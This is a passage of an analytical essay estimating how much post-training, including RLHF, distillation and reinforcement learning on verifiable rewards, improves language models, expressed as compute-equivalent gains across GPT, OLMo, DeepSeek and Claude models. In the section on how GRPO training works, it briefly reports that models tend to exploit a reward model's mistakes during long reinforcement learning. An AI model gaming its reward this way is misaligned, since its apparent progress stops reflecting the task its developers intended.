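Ouyang and colleagues call the lost points an "alignment tax". They reduced it with the last term of the objective, which rewards predicting pretraining text. The largest model's SQuADv2 score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 without that term, but only to 59.9 with it. When the prompt contained solved examples, InstructGPT caught up with GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP. Both benchmarks compare the words of an answer with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply loses points. Much of the apparent loss may therefore have come from a change in how the model phrased its answers.

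Some of the apparent gains may have the same cause. A base model that knows an answer may fail to give it, or give it and then write on until the grader can't tell which part was the answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared checkpoints of open models before reinforcement learning and found that some of their low scores partly reflected such output habits. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave Ministral 3 14B Base 2.5% and DeepSeek V3 Base 2.7%, far below the post-trained versions of the same models. The base models answered every question but seldom supplied the analysis it asked for. DeepSeek V3 is much the larger of the two, so pretraining compute seems to do almost nothing for a base model's score here, and a CEG would be huge or undefined. (The base models also had different prompts and output limits, which may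 account for part of the gap.)

A fairer test of ability gives the base model all the help with format that it needs. OpenAI ran one for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF, with a prompt that contained worked examples. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15:

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
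|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Many of these changes are small in absolute terms. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so a rise of 12 percentage points is three more correct answers. Based on the average change, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of RLHF would be about 1.

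OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially altered the base model's capability, but its test left out the tasks on which RLHF was most likely to help. OpenAI did not compare the base and RLHF models on free-response questions, because following instructions probably helps a model there regardless of what it knows. On METR's agent tasks, OpenAI's post-training sharply raised GPT-4's success rate. An agent has to keep to a format and a goal over many steps, and a few examples in the prompt may not be enough to make a base model do that.

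*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports an experiment whose results agree with those from the exams. It tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when told what was wrong with it. GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time at 175 billion parameters and 8.7% at about 7 billion. The corresponding InstructGPT models succeeded 35.6% and 5.4% of the time. The larger models did much better, but instruction training did not improve the results at either size.

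Researchers tuned models on instructions before InstructGPT, mostly with academic data. FLAN, a 2021 collection, and the similar T0 restate existing language datasets as instructions, such as "translate this sentence" or "does this passage imply that claim?". According to Ouyang and colleagues, studies of this kind consistently found that the tuned models also improved on types of task missing from the training data. Style alone doesn't easily explain these gains, which were on ordinary benchmarks.

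The gain from instruction tuning depends heavily on how closely the training examples match the test. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of academic datasets. On customers' prompts, the tuned model did about as well as plain GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the tuned model's 78% of the time. Classification and question answering dominate the academic datasets but made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

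### Open models with a checkpoint for each stage

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models, and OpenAI released neither their training data nor their intermediate versions. The Allen Institute for AI releases both for its OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. After the main pretraining run, the models are trained briefly on selected text, a stage called "midtraining", and then extended to longer documents. Post-training consists of supervised tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as RLHF does, but *InstructionCP* (2024) lists it among the methods that don't use a separate reward model.

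A large jump comes before anything that the institute calls post-training:

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other subjects, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B after pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 | 71.9 |
| 7B after midtraining | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| 32B after pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| 32B after midtraining | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 |

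Midtraining increased the smaller model's training tokens by less than 2%. Afterwards, the smaller model outscored the larger one's pretraining checkpoint on mathematics and code, although the larger model had used about four times the compute. The lower-bound method therefore gives midtraining a CEG above 4 there. The smaller model still scored lower on the multiple-choice questions, so the CEG for those is below 4.

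The midtraining data include instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A base model from 2025 has therefore already had some of the training that separated InstructGPT from GPT-3, so comparing it with its finished version misses that part of the gain. In *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on everyday how-to procedures, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 1.6 after pretraining, 6.4 after midtraining and 6.0 after post-training, so all of the improvement came during midtraining.

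Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each of the three post-training stages for their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. They also found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised tuning. Part of the benefit of DPO therefore appears only after reinforcement learning, and a score taken straight after DPO would not include it.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared the three checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct, the 7-billion-parameter version tuned for short answers, on sums with numbers of two, four and six digits. Each checkpoint answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Only the last checkpoint, after reinforcement learning, did significantly better when it wrote out its reasoning, by 6.2 percentage points. When Dalton gave each checkpoint the reasoning that another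 had written, all three did best with the reasoning from the last one. However, the last checkpoint's gain did not differ significantly from the supervised checkpoint's, and the study tested only addition, which is a narrow task.

The previous generation gives a better idea of how far the older methods reach. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes supervised tuning and DPO, followed by a modest round of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, competition problems and instructions with checkable constraints. It uses the evaluation categories of Tülu 3, an earlier open post-training recipe. Ettinger and colleagues later tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct beside their own reasoning model:

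| Benchmark | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.6 | 80.6 |

OLMo 2 Instruct followed instructions well but solved hardly any competition problems. Its base model scored 75.0 on MMLU, so post-training seems to have added about two points of general knowledge, if the two test formats are comparable. The differences between the columns can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, since Olmo 3 also had better pretraining data and writes much longer answers. Still, the left-hand column is good evidence that a model can get the full benefit of instruction and preference tuning and remain weak at hard problems.

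### Learning from a stronger model

Supervised tuning can greatly raise problem-solving scores when a stronger model writes the training examples, a method called distillation. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes a well-known early case, Orca. Microsoft researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer many varied questions with detailed explanations, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 6 million of the answers. This took about 2.5% of the smaller model's pretraining compute. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests.

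Davidson and colleagues put the CEG at about 10, but the figure depends on a guess about ChatGPT's training compute. They assumed it was between that of GPT-3 and a tenth of GPT-4's, which is 4 to 24 times Orca's, and took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. ChatGPT and Orca also come from different model families.

More recently, Ettinger and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 32B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version scored 70.3 on AIME 2024, against 15.7 for the ordinary one, and 79.5 against 49.9 on LiveCodeBench. It was slightly worse at following instructions, and its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how well people would like a chatbot's answers, fell from 81.9 to 26.2. This is almost the reverse of what RLHF did for GPT-3. The gains from supervised tuning evidently depend on the content of the examples.

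Distillation can't move the frontier in the same way, because it needs a teacher better than the student, and the best model has none. The compute accounting also leaves out the teacher's compute, as it did for DistilBERT. Davidson and colleagues use estimates that put GPT-4's training compute at about 240 times Orca's. A CEG of 10 fairly describes what Orca's developers saved, but they could save it only because OpenAI had already trained the larger models. If researchers measure progress by how little compute it takes to match last year's best result, distilled models will make progress look faster than it is at the frontier.

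A model learns more from another model's answers when those answers are independently checked. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a small model learned to solve programming puzzles from a larger model's solutions. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it trained on all of the solutions, and to 38.2% when it trained only on those that ran correctly. Running the code adds information that the larger model may not have had about which of its solutions were correct. A model can also learn from its own checked solutions in the same way, without a larger model.

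### The contribution after 2022

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 130 on human preference measures the one-time jump from GPT-3 to InstructGPT in early 2022, before ChatGPT. Later models could only improve on that level, so the figure does not show how much post-training added per year afterwards.

Post-training kept improving. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the developers of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, raised its average score from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. It also quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. Neither case isolates the gains from instruction tuning and human feedback, because the essay counts midtraining and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards as post-training,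 and Claude 3.7 was already a reasoning model.

The essay argues that this training can teach more than style. It traces the opposing view to *LIMA*, which held that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. The essay accepts that a few thousand examples can transform a chatbot's manner, but argues that different data could change its performance far more. In its example, a base model practises some mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, learns to write out its reasoning, and then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. On that account, the small effect of RLHF on GPT-4's exam results reflects the kind of training OpenAI was using at the time rather than a limit on what later training can do.

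Instruction tuning and human feedback greatly improve instruction following, and no GPT-3 model without them was large enough to match the tuned models. The evidence that they improve hard problem-solving is much weaker. GPT-4's average exam score barely changed after this training, OLMo 2 Instruct solved about one AIME problem in twenty, and the largest gain from supervised tuning came from imitating a model that could already reason. No developer appears to have published a controlled compute-equivalent gain for instruction tuning and RLHF on a frontier model from 2023 or 2024, so their effect on hard problems in those years is small or unmeasured.

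## Gains from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

Distillation needs a teacher that can already reason, and DeepSeek produced one mainly by having a model practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. The best-known estimate is that such training improved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. The plausible range is from no gain to the equivalent of a hundredfold increase.

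### How the training works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had their model write 16 answers to each problem and trained it with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Here G is the number of answers to the problem, rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Aᵢ is the "advantage" of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

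Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each of the other three (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one would have had −1.73. A right answer therefore counts for more when the model rarely finds it. If only one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is 3.9. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

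GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it. It then adjusts the parameters to increase the average of these products. A limit on the ratio keeps a single update from changing the model too much. Like RLHF, GRPO penalizes drift from a reference model. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from its starting point.

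PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, usually needs a second network about as large as the model being trained to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That prediction is difficult for long chains of thought because the model may later abandon what it wrote at the beginning. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, which saves the compute that the second network would need.

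The checking program checks only the final answer, so nobody has to write out solutions or judge the steps. A faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer earns the full reward. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning problems because they had found that a model tends to exploit a reward model's mistakes during a long run of reinforcement learning.

A right-or-wrong reward can only reinforce something the model already does now and then. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a deliberately trivial task that rewarded a model only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. In a group of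 16 answers, the chance that at least one earns a reward is 43% at a success rate of 3.5%, but only 8% at a rate of 0.5%. By giving partial credit for near misses, Clay and colleagues could teach behaviour that the base model almost never showed.

The gain from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards depends on what the model learned in pretraining. DeepSeek's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of its web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this data enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The same training might have achieved much less on a weaker base model.

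### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest public test of the method, because it went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. It was prompted to reason before answering, and the reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in their proper places. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 answers each, so the 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million answers.

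Over the run, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With majority voting over 16 answers, it reached 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for students who enter the competition. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so part of the improvement came from extra inference compute. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit after 8,200 steps, both the score and answer length jumped.

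The training took little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point, uses 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. Even if all 5.3 million answers had run to the length limit, generating them and training on them would have taken about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.9% of the pretraining compute. The true share must be lower, although this count leaves out some of the extra compute that long texts require.

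The AIME results show a large gain on competition mathematics, but they don't establish its size in compute. The odds of a correct answer rose from 0.18 to 3.5, an increase of 2.95 in the log-odds. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on how fast plain models improve on AIME as their compute grows. If their log-odds rose by 1.386 for each tenfold increase in compute, as on the steeper curve in the earlier example, the CEG would be about 130. At half that slope, it would be about 18,000. DeepSeek has released too few models of one kind to show which slope is closer.

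### The estimate of about tenfold

OpenAI's models provide a longer series to fit a curve to. The main estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025), which applied the sigmoid method to the GPT series.

Ho and Berg compared o1-high, which is o1 on its highest reasoning setting, with GPT-4o as its non-reasoning counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, they found a CEG of about 9, meaning that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1-high. They think o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. If that is right, the efficiency gain was at least 7.5 (9 divided by 1.2).

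They repeated the calculation for o1-preview, for o1 on its medium setting and for o3-high, again with GPT-4o as the counterpart. They also added two mathematics tests, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the real competition. (They had no Mock AIME score for o1-high.)

Ho and Berg also studied Anthropic's models, treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic describes 3.7 with extended thinking off as an upgraded version of 3.5. Ho and Berg calculated the CEG with thinking off and with several limits on how many tokens the model could write, and part of the gain appeared even with thinking off. The results resembled those for OpenAI's models. Across both families, the estimates were between 1 and 100, with a central figure of about 10.

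The estimates also varied between tests, even within mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 thinking tokens, had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models had a larger CEG on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude's was larger on MATH.

Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training may have been a bigger advance than the Transformer or the mixture-of-experts design, at least on these benchmarks. The comparison with the Transformer is doubtful, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer had a larger advantage over the LSTM even in very small models.

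Several things could have thrown these figures off, and Ho and Berg point out most of them:

- **The base models are guesses.** OpenAI has not said which model it trained o1 or o3 from. o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's current index, GPT-4.1 accounts for nearly half of the distance between GPT-4o and o3, so the CEG for o3 may credit reasoning training with improvements that came from somewhere else.
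- **The curve has few points.** The GPT series contains only a handful of models with both a compute estimate and a score on these tests. Every compute figure is itself an outside estimate.
- **Some models may have seen the test questions.** This would raise the CEG if it helped the reasoning models more, and lower it if it helped the ordinary ones more.
- **Pretraining improved along the series.** Ho and Berg warn that their CEG may be too low for this reason.

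The last of these could matter a great deal. If half of the rise in log-odds along the GPT series came from better methods and half from compute, the true slope would be half the fitted one, and an apparent CEG of 10 would really be 100. Nobody knows the actual proportion, but this error makes the CEG look too small, while most of the others could bias it in either direction.

A tenfold gain is therefore a fair middle estimate for the first reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. This estimate is based on two developers' models from 2024 and early 2025.

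### Which tasks improved

The estimate is based on three tests where reasoning ought to help. To see how widely the gain applied, Ho and Berg compared the average scores of ordinary and reasoning models on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for matched pairs. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. On most of the others, the reasoning models scored more than five percentage points higher.

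Reasoning models improved most in mathematics. On Mock AIME, they scored far above the slow upward trend of ordinary models. They did little better than the trend on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a benchmark of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview improved little on GPT-4o in personal writing and editing. On such tasks the CEG is about 1.

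How easily a computer can mark answers does not fully explain where reasoning models improve most. Developers can train on mathematics because a computer can mark it, while nobody has a reliable program for marking short stories. Yet reasoning models have less of an advantage on GeoBench, even though its answers are coordinates, which are easy to check. Ho and Berg suggest that models' weakness with images holds them back there and that developers have put less effort into the task. But reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, a test of physical understanding that also uses images. They also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for original answers to open-ended questions, although OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute and users thought well of its writing.

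DeepSeek's records give a closer view, because they include checkpoints immediately before and after a round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, was hard to read and was weak at general writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in stages. It first tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on checkable problems. More supervised tuning followed, and then a last round of reinforcement learning that included people's preferences. The first round of reinforcement learning had these effects:

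| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 6.7 | 25.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 39.6 | 44.6 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 |
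| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred chatbot answers) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers to hard requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Scores improved on nearly every test with a definite answer. Instruction following did not change, and one of the two preference scores rose while the other fell. Guo and colleagues conclude that this training considerably improves reasoning but has limited influence on preference. The table understates the effect of reinforcement learning because the "before" model had already been trained on reasoning that R1-Zero produced.

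A program can also check software repairs by running tests. But the tests take a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on these tasks. R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek-V3. The gains depend on whether developers can check answers quickly enough to do it millions of times, and whether they choose to.

An improvement on 90% of benchmarks wouldn't imply an improvement in 90% of the work people want done, because benchmarks come disproportionately from the tasks on which reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards works best. Both the benchmarks and the training need a quick and reliable way to mark answers. DeepSeek's reasoning problems consisted of 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 in logic. These are much the same formats as AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because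 it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct, and tests that ask only for final answers leave them out too.

Developers may also tune their models to particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, whose statistical method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, looked for signs of this in AI models in general. They estimated each model's ability twice, first from benchmarks on which frontier developers had published scores and then from benchmarks that none of them had reported. The first estimates were higher by about as much as doubling training compute would add, a difference that could be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of benchmarks, but the test doesn't cover tasks outside any benchmark.

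Ho and Berg expected the benefits to spread but to remain largest where answers are easy to check. They cite OpenAI's work for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems require proofs, as a sign that developers were already finding ways to train on tasks that are harder to verify.

### A second estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing pairs of models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is another way to estimate the gain. The index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a few mathematics and science tests. It also covers Chinese models for which Ho and Berg couldn't fit a curve. The comparison requires a conversion rate between ECI points and training compute. Epoch AI has not published one for this purpose, but it follows from figures in its work, and the calculations below are simple arithmetic on those figures.

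Ho and colleagues measured how capability grows with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family shares the same algorithms and data, so compute is the main thing that differs between its members. They fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b represents the quality of the algorithms, and found an average k of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39, on their original scale. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ECI places the same two models at 130 and 150, so a difference of 0.84 corresponds to 20 points and one original unit to about 23.8. Then

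ECI points per tenfold compute = 0.387 × 23.8 ≈ 9.2.

The three families gave values of k between 0.12 and 0.20, which correspond to between 6.6 and 11 points. A rise of Δ points on the index is then worth

CEG = 10^(Δ / 9.2).

With scores from Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the formula gives these results:

| Ordinary model (ECI) | Reasoning model (ECI) | Rise | CEG at 9.2 points per tenfold compute | CEG at 11 and at 6.6 points |
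|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 | 5 | 4 and 10 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 (144.8) | 5.7 | 4 | 3 and 7 |
| Kimi K2 (140.6) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 5.5 | 4 | 3 and 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 7.5 | 7 | 5 and 14 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 (129.4) | o1 (142.7) | 13.3 | 28 | 16 and 100 |

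The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs are the most useful additions, because they come from different developers and we don't have to guess which models to pair. Both pairs give a CEG of 4 or 5, within Ho and Berg's range but below its centre. The names of the two Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, suggest a common base, but the models are four months apart, and Moonshot may have made other improvements in that time.

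For o1, the new figure is about three times Ho and Berg's 9. Some of the difference may come from the broader set of benchmarks, and some from the slope, since training methods are constant within each Llama family but not across the GPT series. The higher figure is consistent with Ho and Berg's view that their approach underestimates the gain. The same calculation on the original scale, which avoids converting to ECI points, gives 21 for o1.

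#### How sound the exchange rate is

The conversion involves two slightly different scales. The 2025 figure of 2.65 is for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns the anchor score of 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method since then. The mismatch seems small, because the converted 2025 scores of GPT-4.5 and o1 are 136.7 and 141.2, compared with 137.6 and 142.7 in the current table.

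The slope is less certain, but the Llama scores in the current table allow a direct check. From the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compute grows tenfold and the score rises by 15 points. From the 8-billion to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compute grows about fiftyfold and the score rises by 13.6 points, or 8 for each tenfold increase. The CEG for the DeepSeek pair would fall to 2.7 with a slope of 15 points and rise to 6.7 with a slope of 8. The Llama 3.1 models are closer in ability to the pairs in the table, which favours the higher CEG, but Ho and colleagues trusted that family's results less because its slope was unusually low and they couldn't explain why.

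The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 128.6 to 135.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and 137.3 to 140.8 for R1. The CEG would be 1.5 if V3's true score were at the top of its interval and R1's at the bottom, and 21 if the reverse were true. Both scores are unlikely to be that far off at once. The Qwen pair has almost exactly the same spread.

#### What is wrong with the pairs

None of these pairs consists of a model without reinforcement learning and the same model with it. According to Ho and Berg, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1 that was built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. V3 therefore already had some of the skill that the comparison is meant to measure, so the CEG of 5 underestimates the whole gain. Guo and colleagues note that V3 had also been through its own supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen's Instruct model is also a finished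 chatbot, and by mid-2025 developers commonly used reinforcement learning on such models.

The baseline becomes more contaminated over time. In March 2025, two months after R1, DeepSeek released an update of V3 that scores 137.1. Measured against that version, R1's lead shrinks to 2.6 points and its CEG to about 2. The lead is smaller because V3 improved, perhaps with the help of what DeepSeek had learned from R1, and doesn't mean that reasoning training had become less valuable.

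On the other hand, R1 has advantages that don't come from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and these inflate the estimate. Its developers also gave it two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and some training on preferences. It writes much longer answers than V3, so the gain includes the effect of extra inference compute. Epoch AI cautions that developers of open-weight models may optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others, but this would affect the CEG only if they did so more for the reasoning model than for the ordinary one.

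The selection effect also applies to the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A CEG from the ECI covers more kinds of task than one from GPQA Diamond, but a computer can still mark most of them.

#### Models from 2026

No published estimate appears to give a CEG for reasoning training in a 2026 model. The closest comparison in Epoch AI's table is between GPT-5.5 Instant, which scores 143.6, and GPT-5.5, which scores 158.7. The 15.1-point difference would imply a CEG of about 44. However, the table does not show whether the two models share a pretraining run. Instant may be smaller and may also have had substantial reasoning training, so this estimate could be far off in either direction.

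The effect of reasoning training has also become harder to isolate. Developers now include written-out reasoning in midtraining, as the Allen Institute does for Olmo 3, and use reinforcement learning on models they sell for quick answers. To measure what reasoning training adds to a current model, outsiders would need a version trained without it, and developers no longer have much reason to release one.

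## How much of the gain comes from longer thinking

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and also writes far more before it answers. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses both differences as training compute. A CEG of 10 can therefore hide the extra compute used to generate longer output on every query, whereas a plain model with ten times the pretraining compute would still answer briefly.

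### Dividing the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long chain of thought that comes before the reply. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI used this switch to divide the model's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took the CEG without extended thinking as the contribution of training, then divided the CEG with extended thinking by it to get the contribution of thinking:

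CEG with thinking = contribution of training × contribution of thinking.

The two contributions were roughly equal. If the total gain is tenfold, the central estimate, each contributed a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which is half the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The share of the gain that comes from longer thinking depends on how long the model is allowed to think. Higher token limits tended to give larger CEGs, which increases that share even though the training is the same.

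A more serious flaw is that even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. Extended thinking multiplied the output by another 10 to 20, making it 20 to 60 times as long in total. Some of the 3.2 that looks like better training therefore comes from reasoning the model wrote out in its ordinary reply. Ho and Berg give the token counts as a reason to doubt their split, but they don't correct for them.

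Other models probably have the same problem. *ReasonLab* (2026), a comparison of prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, found that turning reasoning on helped GPT-5.4 six times as much as it helped Claude Sonnet 4. One possible explanation it gives is that some models already do much of their reasoning in a direct answer. If so, the gain from turning reasoning on depends on how the developer divided reasoning between the two modes, as well as on how much reasoning helps.

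### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used the same Epoch AI data to correct for answer length. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at its various settings against the average number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. Ord then read from the line the score at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer length. The difference between that score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training, with answer length held equal. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

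The last column of the table roughly converts Ord's percentage points into compute, assuming a total CEG of 10 on each test. The exponent is the share of the total points, so 6 points out of 34 become 10^(6/34), or 1.5.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers | CEG left at equal length, if the total is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | 1.5 |
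| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | 2.4 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | 1.2 |

All three values are below the 3.2 that Ho and Berg's method gives for training. The MATH figures show why. The longest answers on MATH were about 30 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and the extra length added 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, writing two to three times as much would add 6 to 9 points, at least as much as the training added at equal length. Half or more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on MATH with extended thinking off may therefore have come from its longer replies.

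Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortest answers were still about twice as long as its predecessor's, so Ord had to extend the line beyond the data to compare the two models at equal length. A small error in the slope could change a gain of 4 or 6 points considerably. The trend also can't stay linear as scores approach 0% or 100%, which matters most for Mock AIME. Ord reports that with every S-shaped curve he fitted, the gain at equal length remained much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

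Ord also assumes, as Ho and Berg do, that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had improved the base model in the meantime, some of the gain at equal length would come from that improvement, and reinforcement learning would account for even less of it. The larger limitation is that all three results come from one pair of models. Ord suggests repeating the analysis on other companies' models and on successive generations of reasoning models, where more reinforcement learning might improve performance at every length.

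### Why the split depends on the question

Ord's percentages show fairly well who pays for the improvement and when, but they are a poor guide to what caused it, because the line describes only the trained model. Nobody measured what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored if it had written 30 times as much.

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained nothing from writing more, because an untrained model that writes at length mostly repeats itself, then training is worth 6 points on MATH at the short length and all 34 points at the long one. If it could instead have gained 20 points through majority voting, training is worth 14 points at the long length. The same scores fit both cases. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use long chains of thought, so his finding is about how much of the gain requires extra inference compute, and "82% from inference" doesn't mean that a developer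 could have had 82% of the gain without the training.

Ord's division is the useful one for forecasting the cost of running these models, but it understates how much training methods have improved. The whole CEG of 10 overstates that improvement unless the running cost appears next to it.

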